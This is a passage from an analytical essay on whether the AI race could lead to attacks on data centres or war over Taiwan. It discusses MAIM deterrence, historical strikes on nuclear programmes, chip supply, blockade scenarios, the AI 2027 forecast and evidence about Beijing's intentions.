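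MAIM's defenders want to keep data centres vulnerable because they think this discourages a bid for dominance. A second reply under Wildeford's article suggests that states might agree to keep their chips concentrated and disclose where they are, even once technology made it possible to disperse them. An advantage of RAND's approach is that a government can begin alone, without trusting anyone. Its weakness is that if China could see that American data centres would be out of reach in two years, it would have a reason to attack them before then.

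### Whether a threat to attack would be believable

MAIM also works only if a rival is willing to accept the consequences of an attack. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as warning that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. The review's wording, "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", was vaguer, but a Chinese leader could not safely ignore it. An open missile strike on an American data centre would be riskier still. China might well choose to wait and risk being dominated later rather than risk nuclear war now.

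Most people now see training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Wildeford and Delaney think this attitude would have to change before MAIM could work. They also doubt that an American president would back down when threatened, because this could look like giving in to blackmail. The president might instead promise massive retaliation and order companies to protect their data centres. Wildeford and Delaney call this policy risky but not obviously worse than MAIM without agreed red lines.

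Hendrycks and Khoja reply that no superpower would stay passive, and that the right stabilising measures could make use of this reaction. A superpower probably would react, but it could do so in many ways other than attacking, such as building more nuclear weapons or stealing the model. According to the second reply under Wildeford's article, theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Counting theft as sabotage makes MAIM easier to defend, since everyone expects China to spy, but much less useful for predicting whether China would use force.

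Secret sabotage is more believable than a missile strike because, as Mueller notes, a government can't easily threaten to punish an attacker it may never identify. But secrecy makes sabotage a poor warning. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, engineers will look for a bug and try again. To discourage the whole project, the attacker would have to let the other government know who was responsible and what would make the attacks stop, which brings back the risk of retaliation. None of the replies fully solves this problem.

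### Iraq, China and Iran

Governments have faced similar decisions about nuclear programmes. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Iraq was already fighting Iran and had no nuclear weapons. It did not retaliate militarily. The raid destroyed the reactor, but Saddam Hussein then expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam more determined to build one.

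The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. Kennedy's envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes and covert sabotage. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a strike would delay the programme by a few years at best, that the United States might not know where all the facilities were, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. In September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later. The bomb used enriched uranium, which surprised American analysts, who had expected plutonium.

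This is the best historical case for the RAND view, because American leaders worried about the right things and still held back. But they held back partly because they thought the shift in power would be tolerable. Leaders who expected a rival's superintelligence to make their own nuclear weapons useless would be weighing a much worse outcome.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its leading nuclear scientists. The United States joined in nine days later and bombed three sites, including the enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran, which also had no nuclear weapons, fired missiles at Israel throughout the fighting and, near the end, at an American base in Qatar after giving warning. A ceasefire followed within days. According to an early American intelligence assessment, the attacks delayed Iran's programme by a few months, but the Pentagon later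 said the delay was closer to two years. International inspectors lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were fighting again.

The attack on Iran counts against the view that uncertainty would prevent an attack. Only three months before it, American intelligence agencies had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, so Iran had not crossed an obvious line. The attackers went ahead even though they could not be sure of destroying everything. Iran's buried plant and many trained scientists made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

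The more important difference from the AI race is that Iraq, China and Iran all lacked nuclear weapons when other governments were deciding whether to attack them. In 1969, during a border conflict, the Soviet Union hinted that it might strike China's nuclear facilities. By then China had a small nuclear arsenal, and the Soviet Union did not attack. This is only weak evidence that the arsenal deterred it, because China's size and American opposition, among other reasons, also favored restraint. Still, a country thinking of attacking the American or Chinese AI industry today would face a far larger arsenal than the Soviet Union did.

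Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack, but attacking a nuclear power's AI project in peacetime would mean starting a war with that country, which is a much bigger step than continuing one. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia to strike airfields, hitting bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine had already been fighting a Russian invasion for more than three years.

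### Attacks on data centres in wartime

In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks disrupted Amazon's cloud services in the region, and the company advised customers to move their work elsewhere. The episode confirms that data centres are vulnerable, but also that their owners can shift some of the work to other sites. It is poor evidence for MAIM, because Iran was not trying to stop an American bid for superintelligence and the buildings were outside the United States.

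Iran's attack fits another possibility that Mueller raises, in which a war begins for other reasons and AI facilities then become targets. His example is a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, in which either country might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy and armed forces or to force concessions. Many of the objections to a preventive attack would be much weaker in such a war, because the two countries would already be fighting and neither government would need to recognise the last moment before superintelligence.

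## The view that the AI race makes war over Taiwan more likely

Besides supplying targets in a war over Taiwan, the AI race might help to cause one. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) make one of the clearest cases for this in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. They argue that American AI companies are ahead largely because they can buy superior chips made in Taiwan, while export controls increasingly keep those chips from China. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead, they might try to take the island and cut off America's supply of chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think Taiwan's political status will still matter most to Beijing, with AI as an added incentive.

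People who connect AI with a war over Taiwan often treat four arguments as one, though the arguments involve different aims and kinds of force. Only one of the four depends on leaders believing in AGI.

| How the race could lead to war | Aim | Likely use of force | Must leaders believe in AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China captures the chip factories | Control of the best chip supply in the world | Invasion, or pressure that ends in surrender | No |
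| China cuts off American companies | Slower American AI | Blockade, strict quarantine or attacks on the factories | Yes, or in something almost as decisive |
| China attacks earlier than it had planned | Taiwan itself, before the odds get worse | Invasion or blockade | No, if they expect AI to improve ordinary weapons |
| The United States commits itself more deeply | Protection of its own chip supply | American intervention, or a Chinese attack to forestall it | No |

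### Capturing the factories

Beijing might want TSMC for itself, because a country that controlled the best chip factories could decide who got the chips and on what terms. In a 2024 report, Gabriel Collins and Andrew Erickson say that annexing Taiwan could help China achieve global preeminence, and perhaps let it dominate the world economy even under sanctions (Andrew Erickson's website, 2024). That could appeal to a leader who knew nothing about AGI, but one who expected AI to transform the economy would value the factories even more.

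Seizing the factories would be a good reason to invade only if they survived the fighting and kept working afterwards, and both are doubtful. The machines need parts and servicing from ASML and other foreign suppliers, and many of the engineers might flee or refuse to work. China might still get some chips out of the factories, but it would struggle to keep them producing the most advanced ones. Cheng (2026), in *How Taiwan Became the Chipmaker for the World*, criticises officials in both countries for treating advanced technology as a finite thing that a state can stockpile and deny to others. She sees technology as a gradual process that no government can confine to one place.

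The United States might also destroy the factories. Elbridge Colby, now the under secretary of defense for policy, repeatedly said before his nomination that American forces should destroy TSMC if China invaded. As Cheng recounts, a paper in the US Army War College's journal argued that threatening to do so would deter Beijing. The threat might well work if Beijing wanted the factories, but it would do little to deter Beijing if its only aim was to keep chips from American companies, because destroying the factories would achieve that aim.

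Pressuring Taiwan without invading would avoid some of these problems. In *Silicon Hegemon*, Collins and Erickson (2023) ask whether China could take over the industry this way. If a long quarantine persuaded a Taiwanese government to accept Beijing's terms, the factories and most of their staff would still be in place, and American forces would have no invasion fleet to attack. But foreign suppliers could still refuse to deal with the new owners, so Beijing would also need other governments to accept the settlement.

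### Cutting off American AI

If Beijing's aim is to slow American AI, it doesn't need Taiwan's chip factories to keep working. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) distinguishes two common fears: that China will take over Taiwan's chip industry, and that a conflict will disrupt chip supplies as a side effect. In this third case, disrupting supplies would be the purpose of the conflict. China would lose chips too, but might accept that if American companies lost more.

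The idea has some precedent. The United States has spent years trying to slow Chinese AI by withholding chips, and China has restricted exports of rare earth metals and magnets that American industry needs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see China's restrictions as a sign that it is increasingly willing to escalate. Still, using force to stop a third party from selling something is a much greater escalation than refusing to sell it oneself.

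In September 2025 the economist Samuel Hammond told the House Oversight Committee that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would cause a global depression, because Beijing would choke off the supply of advanced chips. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* reports his testimony and adds its own inference that China's leaders might accept a depression if they emerged far stronger. Eyck Freymann of Stanford's Hoover Institution told Rest of World's *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage* that the shock from a serious disruption would dwarf anything since the Second World War.

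Leaders would accept a cost this large only if they expected AGI, or something nearly as decisive. A government that expected AI to add only a percentage point or two to American growth would not accept a depression to prevent it. Hammond also thought human-level AI was likely by 2029, but another part of his testimony suggests a reason for Beijing to hold back. He worried that the United States might build AGI while China put it to work in factories and got the growth. If Chinese leaders expected that too, they would want American research to continue.

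It is also unclear whether China would gain ground. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that a conflict would almost certainly slow AI progress in general. But it suggests that the United States might keep a good part of its advantage, because China also relies on Taiwan for much of its computing power.

Existing data centres would also keep running. Suppose the United States has 16 times as much AI computing power as China, as 80,000 Hours estimates, and that both countries would normally double theirs in a year. If a blockade cut American companies' supply of new chips by 80% and Chinese companies' by 25% (both percentages are illustrative), the American advantage after a year would be about 11 to 1. The United States would have 40% less computing power than it had planned, a serious setback, but China would still be far behind.

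Beijing would have the strongest reason to cut off the chips if it learned that an American breakthrough was a few months away, but by then the company might already have all the chips it needed. A blockade would be more effective several years earlier, when Chinese leaders would have much less reason to expect superintelligence.

### Attacking before the odds get worse

Beijing claimed Taiwan long before anyone worried about an AI race, so the race might affect when it attacks more than whether it wants the island. This is Powell's commitment problem again, applied to Taiwan. If American and Taiwanese forces used AI to build better drones or find Chinese ships more quickly, an invasion that could succeed in 2028 might fail in 2033. To see a reason to attack early, Chinese leaders would only need to believe that AI will improve their opponents' weapons, which is far easier to believe than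 that it will become superintelligent.

Export controls could add to the pressure by weakening the silicon shield, since they leave China with less to lose from a war. The American rule of November 2026 has this effect, and the ban on foreign foundries that Chinese regulators are considering would too. Neither removes the shield entirely, because the restrictions apply mainly to the most advanced chips, and Chinese manufacturers still buy many other chips from Taiwan.

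TSMC's move to Arizona gives China another reason to act early if it wants to blockade Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out that a blockade would hurt American AI less once factories in the United States could meet more of its demand for chips. In August 2025, they thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwanese chips before 2030. Even chips made in Arizona had to go back to Taiwan for packaging at the time.

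Progress since then has been slow enough to support their estimate. In June 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that only one of TSMC's six planned factories in Phoenix was operating, with one more due to open that year, and that the company was having trouble finding engineers. Taiwan also requires TSMC's foreign factories to stay at least two generations behind its best technology at home, according to CNBC's *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*. An analyst quoted there expected the silicon shield to stay strong until the end of the decade. But the slow progress in Phoenix and Taiwan's limits on foreign factories would also make a blockade more damaging to the United States during those years.

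Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that several political dates fall close together. Xi has ordered China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, a Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader, and Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028. These dates make for a tense period, although Xi's order does not mean he has decided to invade.

Beijing also has good reasons to wait. Its chip companies are expanding, which should make China less dependent on Taiwan, and its armed forces have been growing stronger relative to the island's. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also mention China's fragile economy, doubts about whether its military is ready, and the possibility that its leaders consider AGI overhyped. AI gives Beijing a reason to hurry only if it helps the other side faster than chip expansion and military growth help China. Even then, an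 early attack would need a reasonable chance of success. If Beijing expected to lose badly this year, the prospect of losing even more badly later would not be a reason to attack now.

### A greater American stake in the island

Dependence on Taiwan's chips could also pull the United States into a war that China started for other reasons. Goldstein (2026), in *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, raises a similar concern about TSMC's investment in America, which he puts at $250 billion for ten factories. He welcomes the factories but fears they will give the United States a large economic interest in protecting Taiwan. He says the investment could come to look like a large bribe meant to force Washington to defend the island. He thinks protecting TSMC's plants could not justify fighting a nuclear-armed China.

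Goldstein accepts that, in theory, factories in Arizona should make Taiwan matter less to the United States. His worry is more convincing for the period before those factories can work independently. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told CNBC in January 2026 that the company would keep developing its most advanced technology in Taiwan because its researchers and factory engineers have to work closely together. The United States could therefore spend several years with far more money and political pride invested in TSMC while still needing Taiwan almost as much.

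Even a president who doesn't believe in AGI might fight over Taiwan to protect the supply of chips for cars, phones and weapons, or to prevent a depression. A president who expected AGI soon would have an even stronger reason.

A greater American stake in Taiwan could still make war less likely, because China might be less willing to attack if it expected American forces to come. Suppose there is a 10% chance that China attacks and a 50% chance that the United States then fights, so the chance of war between them is 5%. If dependence on chips raises the chance of American intervention to 80%, and this lowers the chance of a Chinese attack to 5%, the chance of war falls to 4%. But if the chance of an attack falls only to 8%, the chance of war rises to 6.4%. The deterrent effect depends on Beijing noticing that Washington has become more willing to fight, which strategic ambiguity makes harder.

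Washington could make its intentions clearer, but that has dangers too. A formal defence treaty or a large American garrison might convince Beijing that it would soon lose Taiwan for good and had to act before the troops arrived. Taiwan might also do less to defend itself, which would make an attack easier. Defense Priorities thinks faith in the silicon shield has probably contributed to the island's low defence spending.

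However, American policy isn't clearly moving in this direction. Trump's "bargaining chip" remark and his reported words to Xi in November hardly suggest that the need for chips has committed him to fight.

### From a breakthrough to a quarantine

These pressures might combine in a crisis. Suppose Chinese intelligence reports that an American company has automated nearly all of its AI research and may be far ahead of everyone else within a year. The analysts can't rule out that the company's managers are exaggerating to attract investors.

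Beijing could ignore the report, try to steal the model, sabotage the company or propose talks. Theft would look much better to Beijing than a blockade, because it could give China the new technology as well as narrow the gap. Washington could keep the project secret and improve its security, or try to reassure China, perhaps by letting inspectors see how the company was using its chips. Taipei would probably know less than either government. It would do best to stockpile fuel and factory chemicals, which would help whatever happened next.

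Suppose the theft fails, the Americans discover it, and Washington responds by tightening export controls. Beijing demands that the company pause its work, and holds military exercises around Taiwan to show that it is serious. Washington could bargain, refuse or send more forces to the region. It could also ask TSMC to ship finished chips early and move engineers to Arizona. That would protect American AI, but Beijing might conclude that a blockade would achieve nothing unless it came soon.

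Taipei would face a difficult choice over whether to let the engineers go. Agreeing would please the United States but weaken its reason to defend the island. If Taipei refused, it might lose American goodwill when it most needed it. It could ask for a firmer promise of defence in return for the engineers, but that might alarm Beijing further.

If the talks fail, Beijing still has milder options than invasion. It could continue the exercises, hold back more rare earths or announce a quarantine, which it could loosen at any time without admitting defeat.

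But a mild quarantine would do little to slow American AI. Finished chips are small and valuable, so they usually leave Taiwan by air. To stop them, China would have to turn back aircraft or cut off the factories' fuel and chemicals. Turning back aircraft would take fighter jets, and a fuel shortage would leave ordinary Taiwanese people without electricity. Either step would make it hard for China to keep calling the operation a customs inspection.

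Taipei could accept the inspections, which would concede some of Beijing's claim to govern the island, or send its own coast guard to protect the ships and risk a shooting incident. It would also have to decide whether homes or chip factories got electricity first. Washington could tell shipping companies to comply while it negotiated, impose sanctions, fly in supplies or escort ships through the inspection zone. Escorts would force Beijing to either let the ships pass or confront the US Navy. A deal that limited the American AI project might end the crisis, but it would teach Beijing that threatening Taiwan works.

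At each stage Beijing has a safer and less damaging option than escalating. If it had a 30% chance of escalating at each of three decisions, the chance of it escalating at all three would be just under 3%. That estimate is probably too low if its leaders believed the first report, since the same fear would influence every later decision. If they didn't believe in AGI, the crisis would probably end with the report.

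### How a published scenario treats Taiwan

In the best-known scenario of this kind, published in April 2025, China also tries theft first. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) imagine an American company, OpenBrain, that automates AI research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027, with a Chinese rival a few months behind. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and they present the scenario as one of many possible futures.

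In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan in mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and is six months behind the United States. Their leader instead merges the country's AI research into one project, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal a model from OpenBrain, the fictional leading American AI company. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. By August the Chinese project is two months behind. Hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips, while doves want to try to steal another model. China is interested in an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

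The story then splits into two endings. In the one where OpenBrain races on, China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. The Americans refuse, and there is still no war over Taiwan. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer, Washington gives it most of its American competitors' computing power, which leaves it with five times as much as the Chinese project. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if Washington won't agree. *AI 2027* says the Chinese "were prepping to invade Taiwan anyway", but they don't attack in this ending either.

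*AI 2027* includes most of the pressures described above but no war, even though its summary warns that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or effective surrender. The speed of events may partly explain this. When the hawks call for action in August, superintelligence is only four months away, so a blockade would have little time to make a difference. The remark about invasion plans fits the idea that AI might bring forward an attack Beijing already had in mind, but it is a guess about Chinese leaders and isn't evidence of what the real ones intend.

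*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, another forum post, describes a different outcome, in which China brings its invasion forward by a year or two to late 2026 because it lacks the chips to keep up. The United States stays out, and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory. As of late November 2026, China had not invaded. In a discussion titled *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a commenter asks Kokotajlo's team what would happen if the United States lost its supply of chips from Taiwan and China ended up with about as much computing power. Neither country would then have enough of a lead to take time to make its AI safe. An attack meant to protect China from American superintelligence could therefore lead both countries to take greater risks with their own systems.

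Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 was the most likely year in their forecasts for AGI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. If AGI takes until the early 2030s, a blockade begun in the next year or two would have time to hold American companies back. A blockade begun in 2031 might achieve much less, because the Arizona factories could by then be supplying many of the American companies' chips. China would therefore have the strongest incentive to cut off these companies' chip supply if its leaders became convinced, before the end of this decade, that AGI was coming but still several years away.

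## The view that the danger to Taiwan has other causes

Beijing's interest in Taiwan may have little to do with AGI. In a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sherry Hsiao argues that the AI race is changing the island's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. China's leaders wanted Taiwan long before large language models became prominent. Xi has tied his legacy to bringing it under Communist Party rule in his lifetime, and Hsiao thinks Beijing would want it even if it were no use to the Chinese economy. Meanwhile, American AI companies keep finding new reasons to need Taiwan. OpenAI, for example, turned to TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first in-house chip.

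If Hsiao is right, anyone trying to predict a war should watch Taiwan's elections and the state of China's armed forces more closely than progress in AI.

### A claim older than the chip industry

China shelled islands held by Chiang Kai-shek's forces in 1954 and 1958, decades before TSMC existed. In 1995 and 1996 it fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, first after the United States let Taiwan's president visit his old university and then before the island's first direct presidential election. China's large military exercises in August 2022 followed a visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. They took place two months before the first broad US controls on AI chips and before the release of ChatGPT.

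Chinese law also treats Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if a major event is about to cause its secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification run out. None of these conditions is economic, though the last is vague enough for leaders to invoke whenever they like. A paper from the John Quincy Adams Society (2026), which favours a restrained American foreign policy, finds that Beijing's public statements have been "remarkably consistent" for more than three decades. According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), Chinese leaders count Taiwan among the "core interests" on which they officially will not compromise.

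This history is good evidence that politics alone can cause a crisis over Taiwan. It is weaker evidence about what would cause a war, because China stopped short of attacking the main island each time. We also can't infer from it how Chinese leaders would react to a technology as powerful as AGI.

### What Xi asked for in May and September

Xi's meetings with Trump in 2026 fit the same pattern. In Beijing in May, he called Taiwan the most important issue in US-China relations and warned that mishandling it could put the whole relationship "in jeopardy" (Chew, 2026, *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan*). Chinese state media released a warning of possible "clashes" while the two men were still talking.

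At the White House on September 24, Xi urged the United States to "adhere to the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence". *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*, by Gan and Jiang, reports that he made a similar request to Biden in November 2024. The United States usually says that it does "not support" independence. Jennifer Welch, who handled China and Taiwan at the National Security Council under Biden and Trump, told Gan and Jiang that "opposing" would imply that the United States was actively trying to contain whatever Beijing saw as pro-independence, and that China would also use the change to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support.

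After the summit, Trump said of Taiwan, "We didn't talk about it too much", and the White House fact sheet did not mention the island directly. He kept to the usual wording on Taiwan at their November meeting, according to the Chinese account.

The two leaders also discussed AI in September, but apparently as a separate subject. Xi called for cooperation to prevent misuse of AI and keep it under human control, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Xi urges Trump to oppose Taiwan independence, cooperate on AI at summit*. The published Chinese remarks don't link AI to Taiwan. This proves little on its own, since a leader who wanted the chip factories would have no reason to say so. Xi's choice to bargain for a change in how Washington talks about independence is more revealing, because that change would weaken Taiwan's political position without improving China's supply of chips.

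### What the 2027 readiness goal means

In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, warned that China could try to take Taiwan within six years. People called this period the "Davidson window", and some treated 2027 as the likely date of a war.

American officials say Xi has ordered the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to be ready by 2027, its centenary. The Department of Defense lists three abilities the PLA is supposed to have by then: to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan, to counterbalance the United States in nuclear and other strategic weapons, and to deter other countries in the region. China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The order sets a target for training and equipment, and leaves open whether Xi will ever order an attack. Beijing has never publicly confirmed the goal.

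In March 2026, US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timetable for unification (Reuters, *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*). The agencies also think Chinese officials recognise that a landing would be extremely difficult and could easily fail. In deciding whether to use force, Beijing would almost certainly consider the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's actions and politics, and whether the United States would intervene, according to a passage quoted in *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan* (Yang, 2026).

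By October, current and former officials considered a Chinese invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). One reason is Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which has left only two active members, including Xi himself, on a Central Military Commission that used to have seven. China also hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Chinese commentators call the complacency that comes from long peace "peace disease", and *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether the PLA is ready for battle.

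The other main reason is Taiwan's presidential election in 2028. Some Chinese officials hope it will bring in a government more open to Beijing's terms. They expect the danger to rise if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth term in a row, especially if President Lai Ching-te is re-elected.

A December 1 report from the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, reaches similar conclusions. In it David Finkelstein, a retired US Army officer, suggests six reasons why China has not attacked, according to World Journal's *亞洲協會報告：2027年非北京設定武統台灣期限*. Beijing still prefers peaceful unification, believes that time is on its side and thinks its present methods of pressure are working. It also fears the political consequences of losing a war, doubts the PLA's ability to fight and has to allow for American intervention.

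Finkelstein's list doesn't include chips or AI. Since he was explaining why China has held back, the omission is weak evidence about whether chips might be a motive for attacking. But if fear of losing Taiwan's chips were an important restraint on Beijing, it should have been on the list. The omission therefore counts more against the silicon shield than against the worry that an AI race could lead to war.

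Brent Sadler of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warns against relying too much on assessments of what China intends. Intentions can change "in a New York second", he told Fox News (*US intel softens on China threat, says no Taiwan invasion planned*), so he would watch where the money and materials are going. His objection is fair, because the intelligence agencies wrote that China does not "currently" plan to invade. If Chinese leaders later came to fear American superintelligence, they could use the forces they had already prepared for unification.

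Beijing's official language is no more reliable a guide. When Beijing left "peaceful" phrases about Taiwan out of important statements in 2025, the Department of Defense took this as a sign that policy was hardening. But in a speech in late September 2026, Xi again spoke of the peaceful development of cross-strait relations.

### Whether Beijing wants the factories

Hsiao's most interesting evidence is that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on using foreign foundries such as TSMC. She argues that if Beijing wanted Taiwan for its chip factories, it would make little sense to cut its own AI industry off from them.

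The proposal comes from a Financial Times report in July 2026, which cited two people involved in the discussions. China's Commerce Ministry had asked companies for their views on the restriction as part of a wider plan to keep Chinese technology out of Western hands. Reuters said in *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* that it could not immediately verify the story and that regulators had yet to make a final decision. According to Xataka's *China va a hacer todo lo posible por ganar la carrera*, the ban would be costly because SMIC, China's leading foundry, and its domestic competitors lag behind TSMC and aren't ready for the extra orders.

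If Beijing adopts the ban, it might be giving up Taiwanese chips because it doesn't intend to seize the factories, or because it is preparing for a war or blockade that would cut off its supply for years. A government planning an invasion in 2030 would want its own chip industry to be as large as possible beforehand. The proposal is therefore evidence against the idea that China would invade to capture the factories, but not much evidence that China isn't preparing to use force.

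The Chinese proposal has since become less important. After the American rule of November 19 took effect, TSMC told affected Chinese chip designers that it would suspend orders using its 16-nanometre process, or smaller and more advanced ones, unless they obtained American licences. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«تي إس إم سي» تشدد قيود تصنيع الرقائق المتقدمة للعملاء الصينيين* reports that some Chinese AI chip companies could use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until that day. Taiwan is also tightening its own rules. *Тайвань рассматривает ужесточение ограничений на продажу чипов для искусственного интеллекта в Китай* (2026) reports that its economy minister told Bloomberg in October, without giving a date for the change, that the government would add AI chips and servers to its list of controlled goods, making unauthorised sales to China a crime.

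China may now be losing TSMC's best services whatever it decides. That could make the factories more attractive to capture, but they would still be very hard to run after an invasion. Even analysts who take the economic motive seriously put politics first. In *Annexation of Taiwan*, Erickson and Collins (2024) expect Beijing to seek political control of the island while trying to capture much of its industry intact.

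### How strong the silicon shield is

The silicon shield relies on both China's and other countries' need for Taiwanese chips. Either need could fail to protect the island while the other still did.

China's reliance on Taiwanese chips will deter it from attacking only if its leaders care enough about the economic damage. If Hsiao is right that Beijing wants Taiwan regardless of any economic benefit, they may not. Leaders might still postpone a war that would cause a depression, even if no economic loss would make them give up their claim to Taiwan.

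Direct sales to China are also a small part of TSMC's business. Mainland customers accounted for 7% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. But this figure understates how much China would lose. For instance, Chinese factories assemble most of Apple's phones, which use processors made by TSMC, but those processor sales count as American because Apple is the customer.

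A quarantine could get around the shield. China's coast guard could let chips out, and let in the fuel and chemicals needed to make them, while claiming the right to inspect every ship. Foreign companies would lose very little, but Beijing would gain some control over the island's trade. China is already attempting something close to this. Lyle Morris, a former Pentagon official who worked on the Asia Society's research, notes that China sent dozens of coast guard ships to waters east of Taiwan in the summer of 2026 to assert its jurisdiction.

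Needing Taiwan's chips also doesn't guarantee that other countries will fight for it. A government whose companies were running out of chips would want the crisis over quickly, and might see pressing Taipei to make concessions as the fastest way to end it. TSMC's American factories could also eventually weaken the incentive to help Taiwan. But David Feith, a former National Security Council official, rejects rumours that the United States could do without Taiwan within 18 months, and expects it to remain heavily dependent for many years (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*).

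### Threatening to destroy TSMC

In their 2021 article "Broken Nest", published in the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed deterring an invasion of Taiwan by threatening to destroy TSMC's factories. They suggested that Taiwan and the United States plan the destruction in advance and make sure Beijing knew about it. The title comes from a Chinese saying that no egg stays whole when the nest falls. Hunter (2023), in *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions may trigger*, calls this "scorched earth" plan outlandish, but the article was the War College's most downloaded paper for two years.

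If China mainly wants the island itself, the threat would make invading more damaging for China but wouldn't remove its reason to invade. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times, which Hunter quotes, rejected the plan partly for this reason, arguing that China would want Taiwan "even if TSMC had never existed".

McKinney and Harris can reply that the harm to China matters too, because China needs chips and losing them in the middle of a war might hurt it badly. But an invasion would probably stop production even if nobody blew up the factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because the company depends on constant contact with foreign suppliers. If Beijing thought it had a 10% chance of getting the factories to work after an invasion, even a threat that was certain to be carried out would take away only a tenth of what they would be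 worth to China in working order. If Beijing saw only an even chance that anyone would carry out the threat, the expected loss would be a twentieth.

Beijing would have good reason to doubt the threat to destroy Taiwan's chip factories. Once Chinese troops had landed, destroying the factories would no longer prevent the invasion, and Taiwan would lose its most valuable industry and American AI companies their main source of chips. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism to make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could cause the disaster that the plan was meant to prevent.

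According to a reply in the journal's next issue, the plan would undermine America's own deterrence strategy. Washington would be telling partners that it was ready to help them "blow up the one industry that makes them economically relevant". If Taiwanese voters came to see the United States as another threat to their livelihoods, they might become less willing to resist China, which would make the island easier to take.

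### What a blockade or war would cost the world

Estimates of the economic damage differ partly because they measure different things. Hunter cites an estimate by Rhodium Group, a research firm, that a blockade would cost the world economy $2 trillion. That figure is the total economic activity that a blockade would put at risk, and most of it, about $1.6 trillion, is the yearly revenue that companies might lose if they couldn't get Taiwanese chips. Lost revenue differs from lost GDP because a company's revenue includes money it pays to others for parts. But Rhodium left out sanctions and any military response, so the full cost could be much higher.

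In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated the loss of GDP directly by combining models of the effects of lost chip supplies, disrupted shipping, sanctions and tariffs, and falling financial markets. It estimated that a war involving the United States would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world GDP, in the first year, and a blockade about 5%. China would lose about 17% of its GDP in the war and 9% in the blockade, while the United States would lose about 7% and 3%.

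These numbers depend on many assumptions about how long the disruption lasts and who joins in, and no recent event is similar enough to test them against. They still make it harder to believe that China would attack simply to slow American AI, because China would suffer more than the United States. But a leader might accept such losses if they saw unification as a historic duty, or believed that American superintelligence would otherwise end Communist Party rule.

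### Where AI could still matter

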